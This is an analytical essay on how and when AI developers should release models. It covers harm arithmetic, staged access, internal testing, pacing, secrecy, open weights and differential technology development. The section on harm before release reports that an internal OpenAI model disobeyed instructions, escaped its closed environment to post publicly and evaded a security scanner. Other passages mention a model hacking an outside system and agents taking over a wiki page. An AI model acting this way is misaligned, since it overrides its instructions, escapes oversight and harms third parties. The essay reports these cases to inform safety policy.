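A rare fault does more harm before it is discovered. Suppose a model causes harm once in a million uses, people use it 10 million times a day, and one harm in 20 leads to a report that the developer acts on. The model then causes about 10 harms a day, so on average 20 harms occur over two days before the developer learns of the fault. If the fix takes another three days, 30 more occur, for a total of 50.

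Now suppose the developer gives access to only 1% of those users. The fault still causes an average of 20 harms before the first useful report, but they take 200 days to occur. Hardly any follow during the three days of repairs. In general, if each harm leads to a useful report with probability d, harms occur at a rate of h a day and a fix takes L days, the expected total is

1/d + hL.

A smaller release lowers h, but only closer monitoring raises d. If the developer watches the small group closely enough to notice half of all harms, the total number falls to about two and discovery takes 20 days. So for serious faults, a small, closely watched release is much better than a large one. If a single failure would be catastrophic, neither kind of release is an acceptable way to find the fault.

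### Letting defenders in first

OpenAI's 2025 post already mentioned limiting a risky model to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. The case for limiting access to trusted users is clearest in computer security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes a "defender's window" in which the people who protect computer systems may have a brief advantage. With early access to the best models, they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models.

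In April, OpenAI had warned that such abilities would probably not stay within a few American labs for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. A head start therefore protects only the organisations that can finish their repairs before it ends. Selected users also find only some kinds of fault. Security engineers testing whether a model breaks into networks will learn little about how it affects a lonely teenager.

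### Harm before any release

A developer that keeps its model in-house can still expose other people to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside OpenAI, the model did things that its deployment tests had not caught.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a good method and was instructed to post the result only on the company's internal Slack, but contest entrants were supposed to post on GitHub, a public site. After an hour, the model found a way out of its closed environment and posted the result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, the model got around a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

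OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step could look harmless by itself. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

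OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment. It is good evidence for limited use under close monitoring, but not for public release, because the public had no access to the model. Keeping the model in-house also didn't keep its discovery from competitors. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but six later record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

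The attack on Hugging Face also began in internal tests, in which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a case at Meta in which a model still in development hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the model's environment incorrectly. Longer testing before release can therefore create risks. These victims hadn't chosen to use the models and had no chance to prepare.

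Safety rules that apply mainly at release can miss such harm. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company had to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability before deploying it. The framework extended this requirement to development only for models at the next level, "Critical". In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one AI company said that some outside safety tests, including those for hacking and for scheming against the developer, had come before broad internal use. Another said the tests came afterwards.

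### From learning by release to waiting for safety

OpenAI's public position shifted as its models grew stronger. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached AI that could improve itself. In his April 2026 principles, Altman expected periods when developers and governments would have to solve serious problems before going further. He also broadened iterative deployment into a strategy for society, which would need time to understand each new level of capability and build defences.

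On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra and pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepted that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. The company had previously monitored only the internal work it considered riskiest, but now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools.

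OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered, and said the security work had delayed its research. Both are safety taxes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and promised stronger safeguards for release. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Altman said in an Axios interview that week, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that he suspected OpenAI would now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Axios took him to mean that companies would have to slow releases so their controls could catch up.

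Altman treated release mainly as a way to make progress on safety in 2023, but by September 2026 he was saying that progress on safety had to come first. Still, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, citing the New York Times, reports that on 18 November he again called contact with reality the only known way to make AI safe. He described the summer's incidents as lessons. The main incidents came from unreleased models, however, so they are poor evidence that a company must release a model to learn from it.

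### Why small releases can hide large jumps

Gradual release gives people time to adapt only if the released models are close to the best ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, guessed in 2025 that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, METR's recent figure, a model that far ahead could complete tasks about 1.8 to 5.7 times as long as the public model can. If using AI for research cut the doubling time to one month, the same delays would make those tasks 8 to 512 times as long.

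The company could still release a slightly better model every month, and progress would look smooth from the outside. Meanwhile, its strongest model could help build the next one, as OpenAI's agents already do. Holding back a product can even speed up that work, because chips that would have served customers can run research agents instead.

A released model could also become far more capable without a new release. Patel imagines copies of one model learning different jobs across the economy and combining what they learn. The result might be functionally superintelligent even if the model never rewrote its own software. A developer that wanted capability to grow in small steps would then have to limit how the copies learn and share knowledge, as well as which models it releases.

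Anthropic has begun to limit its internal use of new models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that the wait could grow. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) notes that Amodei had called for 60 days. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

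How much the wait slows progress depends on how quickly one model helps to produce the next. If that normally takes 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by about 13%. A 60-day wait slows it by 40%. The wait also gives the company time to find faults in a model before it influences its successor.

### Safe Superintelligence's direct attempt

Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024) reports that Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy started their company to build one product, a safe superintelligence. The company plans to treat safety and capability as technical problems to solve together. It promises to avoid the distraction of product cycles and to use a business model that protects its work from short-term commercial pressure. With no interim products to launch, it has less reason to cut its testing short.

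Sutskever thinks this plan also saves resources. In November 2025, he told Patel that the $3 billion his company had raised went further than it seemed, because larger rivals spend much of their computing power on customers and much of their staff's time on product features. If he is right, doing without products could help both speed and safety. But outsiders can't easily check whether safety is staying ahead, and the company has no users to warn it of problems.

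By then, Sutskever was less sure of the plan. When Patel asked if the company still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in avoiding the "rat race" of the market, but said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because it is valuable for the world to see the best AI in use. He added that people find it very hard to imagine future AI from an essay, so developers have to show it to them. He now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance.

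He also said that even a direct attempt at superintelligence would end in gradual release. He imagined the first superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who still had to learn each job by trial and error. That narrows his disagreement with OpenAI to how powerful the first product should be. Gradual release doesn't remove the risk, because limiting the number of users doesn't make the system weaker. If it were misaligned and could escape its developer's control, it might cause harm even with only a few users.

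### Should anyone train AGI in secret?

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide their progress because they fear a public backlash, competition or a shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

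He is most worried about faults that lead an AI to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once AI is more capable than people and has wide access to a company's systems, even one such fault could be catastrophic, and he expects a hurried project to produce several. His ethical objection applies even if alignment succeeds, because a tiny group would have unprecedented power over everyone else and might use it to avoid accountability for the risks it had taken.

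Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race more dangerous. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects China's government to find out about secret AI work, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while most of the US Congress knew nothing. He wants companies to publish what their best internal models can do, along with a safety case (a detailed argument that the system is safe) that anyone can criticise. He also wants them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. He thinks 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower could then go into checking.

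His point about spies doesn't settle how openness would affect competition between American companies, which may know much less about one another. Rivals could use test scores and access to a model to choose which research to pursue, attract investment and train on the model's answers. If the leader wouldn't have spent its extra time on safety, losing that time would do little harm. Requiring openness from all companies would be fairer than leaving it voluntary, which could let reckless firms learn from careful ones without sharing anything in return.

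Giving 10,000 researchers access also creates a risk of misuse, particularly in biology. Small usage limits and close monitoring would reduce this risk, but some safety research requires models without their usual safeguards, and the researchers' requests can look just like an attacker's. Another objection is that a secret leap is unlikely. A reader replying to *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects steady acceleration and heavy competition instead. Kokotajlo accepts that secrecy would also be difficult if AGI had to learn from millions of customers. But his argument doesn't depend on one company getting years ahead, since a lead of a few months may be enough when AI is doing the research.

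The record so far is mixed. OpenAI told the public about Astra's possible hacking abilities weeks before releasing it. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose that a different group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards on site. This gives outsiders far more access than they usually had, though it involves far fewer people than Kokotajlo wants.

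### Open weights

Kokotajlo's proposal does not go as far as publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. Open weights let researchers study a model without the developer's permission and make it harder for one company to control the technology. They also let users remove the safeguards by training the model further. For this reason, OpenAI says that before sharing a model, developers should consider how a malicious user could change it.

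In an early email that Willison (2024) quotes, Sutskever worried that if takeoff were fast and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing was useful for recruiting in the meantime.

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers. Once other people have copies of the weights, a developer can't make them all install a fix, so in the formula above, L has no upper limit for anyone who keeps the faulty version. Publishing weights in small steps therefore doesn't let a developer undo a bad release. A cautious developer could first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights only after long use had revealed no serious faults, but it would lose much of the speed that early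 release was supposed to bring.

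## How should researchers choose among paths when the answer is uncertain?

Researchers can't take back a published idea, just as developers can't take back published weights. Researchers who make AI more capable, hoping that the fastest route to AGI is also the safest, can't undo that work if they turn out to be wrong. But they can choose what to work on first, and some choices make sense either way.

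### Changing the order

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) recommends choosing by differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, researchers would work on vaccines and sensors while governments tried to delay biological weapons. Bostrom recommended this because he thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. People can still influence how quickly different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

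According to *Differential progress*, a wiki entry, Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. It also differs from speeding everything up. Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in 8 years and a defence against it in 10:

| Approach | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | Year 8 | Year 10 | 2 |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 |
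| Everything half as fast | Year 16 | Year 20 | 4 |
| Only the defence 25% faster | Year 8 | Year 8 | 0 |

Changing the overall speed shortens or lengthens the unprotected period but can't remove it. This matters most when the danger comes with the launch itself, as it would with a misaligned AGI, because even a short unprotected period could then be fatal.

Speeding up a defence is also easier to do alone. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that a single developer who misjudges a dangerous technology can build it, but a single backer who judges a defence correctly can also get it built. Suppose ten groups decide independently. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead with a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If each has only a 20% chance of recognising a good defensive project, the chance that at least one funds it is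 89%.

Sandberg's history of bans suggests that they can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities or when hardly anyone wants it. Frontier AI needs huge data centres, but a great many people want it, so this history gives mixed evidence on whether an AI ban would work.

The harder problem is deciding which technologies are protective. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help people deal with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applied the same principle and suggested that delaying AI by a year might reduce the total risk, since AI was probably the most dangerous transition ahead. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.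 He finds that well-informed people disagree about many other cases. For instance, a missile shield protects the country that builds it but may also make that country more willing to strike first. He wants people from different backgrounds to reassess such judgements regularly and independently.

John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate good technology from bad. In a 1955 article quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he wrote that technologies and the sciences behind them were so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would hold back the harmful parts. He thought attempts to keep military science secret worked for perhaps five years. His objection is serious for AI because the same model can protect a computer network or break into it. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues consider the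 strategy of developing protective technologies before harmful ones particularly promising for AI. Sandberg, a coauthor, accepts in his own chapter that it works less well for general-purpose technologies. Still, the strategy requires only a difference in timing, and five years would be a very long head start in AI.

The separation is easier for some uses of AI than for AI itself. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of automated negotiation tools, which could help rivals reach agreements and would barely affect when AGI arrives. A tool that automates research might bring AGI closer, so Forethought would weigh the benefit of having it early against the loss of time to prepare.

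### Two tests for a research project

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) apply this thinking to individual projects. Like the later *Safetywashing* study, they warn that a higher safety score may only reflect a more capable model. They want safety researchers to show that a project improves safety more than it improves general capability, and more than safety would have improved anyway.

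For the first test, a researcher measures how a method changes both a safety score and a general score, such as accuracy at recognising images. Let Δs and Δc be the two changes, and let f be the number of safety points that normally come with each point of capability. The extra gain in safety is then

Δs − fΔc.

If f is 1, a method that adds 6 points of safety and 4 of capability has an extra gain of 2. A method that adds 4 points of safety and none of capability has an extra gain of 4, so it scores higher even though it adds less safety in total. Such methods exist. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that more accurate image models are usually better at spotting unusual inputs, but that some methods improve this skill with little change in accuracy.

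The default also includes what other people would have done. If another team would have found the same method a year later, the project brings its safety benefit forward by only a year. The same reasoning applies to any harm the project does by speeding up AI. A researcher therefore can't claim full credit for the safety benefit while excusing the effect on capability as inevitable.

For example, an interpretability project might search inside a neural network for signs that the model is deceiving its users. This helps people monitor the model without training it to do anything new, so the project should pass the first test unless engineers can use the findings to build a better model. The second test is harder to pass. In a rough 2022 estimate, Hendrycks and Mazeika compared 12 safety problems and rated transparency, their name for this area, as highly important but among the least neglected.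 A researcher would do best to look for a question that other interpretability teams aren't studying.

Training on human feedback does worse on the first test. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on general preferences can make it more capable overall. On the second test, Christiano thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway. A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT's success had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of investment, and credited RLHF with most of that success. Both could be right, in which case the early work on RLHF only made that effect come somewhat sooner.

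A narrower project could use the same technique and do better on both tests. For example, researchers could reward a model for admitting when it is unsure, which would make its answers more honest without giving it much new knowledge. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend this kind of work over making models more accurate in general.

Capability evaluation doesn't change any model, so there are no scores to put into the formula. Its benefits come from the decisions people make with the results. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that many safety commitments apply only once a model reaches a certain capability, so they depend on accurate tests. But the results could also show developers what to improve. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer is more useful to a regulator than to a product team, while a new test of general reasoning helps both. The first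 kind is also less likely to be developed if researchers don't choose to work on it, since companies have little commercial reason to publish tests that might oblige them to slow down.

### Work that improves both

One objection is that these tests steer researchers away from the methods that developers are most likely to adopt. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves provide the example of adversarial training, which teaches an image model to resist inputs designed to fool it but makes the model less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train. Adversarial training does very well on the first test, yet they report that most real-world image classifiers don't use it.

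Suppose one method cuts the risk from each system that uses it by 10 percentage points, but only 5% of systems use it. Another cuts the risk by 3 points and also makes systems more capable, so 90% use it. Across all systems, the first method cuts risk by an average of 0.5 points and the second by 2.7. The second is better unless the added capability raises average risk by more than 2.2 points.

Hendrycks and Mazeika partly account for this. They ask researchers to flag any method that greatly reduces capability, because companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to use it unless regulation requires them to. They also consider the argument that researchers must advance capability to study some long-term safety problems. They reply that many safety problems can be studied without advancing capability and have few people working on them. Many other people are already making AI more capable,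 and safety researchers can use their results.

This is a good guide to where one more researcher would be most useful. It is less persuasive for a method that improves both safety and capability but that nobody outside safety research would develop. For such work, whether someone else would do it soon matters more than whether it also makes a better product.

### What ARC Evals left out

ARC Evals, now METR, had to make such a judgement in 2023. It had tested whether language model agents could carry out tasks such as a targeted phishing attack, and wanted to publish the results so that people could recognise dangerous models in time. But the developer of Auto-GPT had said that a description of the team's earlier tests, in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, inspired him to build his agent. The team thought somebody would have built something similar soon anyway, since the developers of another tool,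 LangChain, had started independently and earlier. It still accepted that its work could help people build more capable agents.

The team left the full transcripts of the agents' work and a more detailed account of the agents' strengths and weaknesses out of its published report. Safety researchers could ask for more, and the team planned to share some of the omitted material with AI companies and policymakers.

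The team's best guess was that fuller publication would have lowered the overall risk and that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved. But some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns, and there had been little public debate, so the team decided to be cautious for the time being.

The team acted against its own best guess because it could publish more later if it had withheld too much, but could never withdraw what it had published. Waiting also did less harm than usual because the people most likely to act on the details could still get some of them. It did more harm to the public and to independent researchers who didn't know what to ask for.

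### A bet at three to one

A choice to favour speed can be treated as a bet in the same way. Suppose that favouring speed lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if the convergence thesis is true, and raises it by 15 points if the thesis is false. If p is the chance that the thesis is true, favouring speed lowers the risk on average only if

5p > 15(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 75%. At 60%, favouring speed adds 3 points of risk on average, even though the thesis is more likely true than false. In general, if speed lowers the risk by B when the thesis is true and raises it by H when it is false, p has to be above H/(B + H).

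These figures are invented, but they show how confident researchers must be to take an unequal bet. That confidence is hard to reach if the case for speed depends on several claims. Two independent claims that are each 85% likely have a 72% chance of both being true. Lewis's point that one option rarely comes first on two different measures is another reason to start with a low p.

A developer that can turn back can accept a lower p. If it could notice the mistake and stop after 5 of the 15 points of harm, p would only need to be above 50%. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, similarly argues that an irreversible investment should have to promise more than a small positive return. A firm can instead run a pilot, learn from it and decide later. But the paper cites a warning that such an option is real only if the firm has a credible right to use it, a limited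 downside and a meaningful decision still to make. A developer that plans to slow down later must therefore be able to do so, and its trial must not be able to cause the catastrophe it is meant to reveal.

Evidence can be worth waiting for even when p is already high enough. Suppose p is 80%, so favouring speed now lowers the risk by 1 point on average. A further study would give a warning in 70% of cases where speed is harmful, and a false alarm in 10% of cases where it is helpful. If the developer favours speed only when there is no warning, the average reduction is

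(0.8 × 0.9 × 5) − (0.2 × 0.3 × 15) = 2.7 points.

The study is worth waiting for if the delay adds less than 1.7 points of risk. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) similarly argues for scaling up any risky technology slowly, so that people can learn whether it is harmful while its use is still small.

Waiting can increase the risk, though. Gan tested his rule for capping the monthly risk from AI with safety research only a quarter as productive as he had assumed. The cap then raised the total risk of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points compared with going at full speed. Development had to slow so much that the lower monthly risk, over many more months, added up to a higher total. Whether the cap raises or lowers total risk depends on how the model represents safety research, so one of the most useful things to find out during a delay is whether the research is making progress.

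Self-interest also changes the bet. Suppose a company values the profit from going faster as much as a 3-point cut in risk. It will go ahead whenever p is above 60%, even though doing so makes everyone less safe when p is between 60% and 75%. The company is also likely to overestimate p. If its estimates usually run 10 points too high, it should wait until its own estimate is above 85%. Safety researchers have interests too, since their grants and reputations may depend on the danger being real.

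Bostrom noticed a similar problem in 2002. Reviews of potentially hazardous physics experiments often relied on the integrity of researchers who wanted the experiments to go ahead. He therefore suggested a public watchdog that could commission reviews in advance. An AI company could likewise have outsiders estimate p, B and H before it knew which answer would suit it.

### A researcher, a company and a funder

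All three could agree on every number in the bet and still reasonably make different choices. One researcher has little effect on when AGI arrives, so the 75% threshold usually matters less than what the researcher is good at and who would do the work otherwise. Someone skilled in human feedback might work on honesty instead of general helpfulness. Someone who happens to find a way to make training much cheaper could show it to a few trusted colleagues before deciding whether to publish.

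A leading company can change the pace of the whole field, so it should take the threshold seriously. It must decide how much to spend on safety work that brings in no customers, such as a search for rare faults. It may have the best evidence about its own models and the strongest financial reason to misread that evidence. Some companies will argue that they must race ahead because their motives are better. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead, and think the money spent on racing might do more good in safety research.

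A funder can support several rival designs for AGI at an early stage, when a small grant might show whether one deserves more money. Forethought warns that the market often funds promising work anyway and that AI may soon make some of it trivially easy to repeat, so it favours projects that have little commercial appeal or depend on slow human work. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought also says that a funder can often speed up protective uses of AI without anyone's agreement, whereas delaying dangerous capabilities may require consensus.

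That freedom is less safe when a project could also make AI more capable, because if only one of ten funders backs it, that funder may be too optimistic. The funder should ask the others why they turned the project down, and could also pay for independent tests of the claims companies use to argue for speed.
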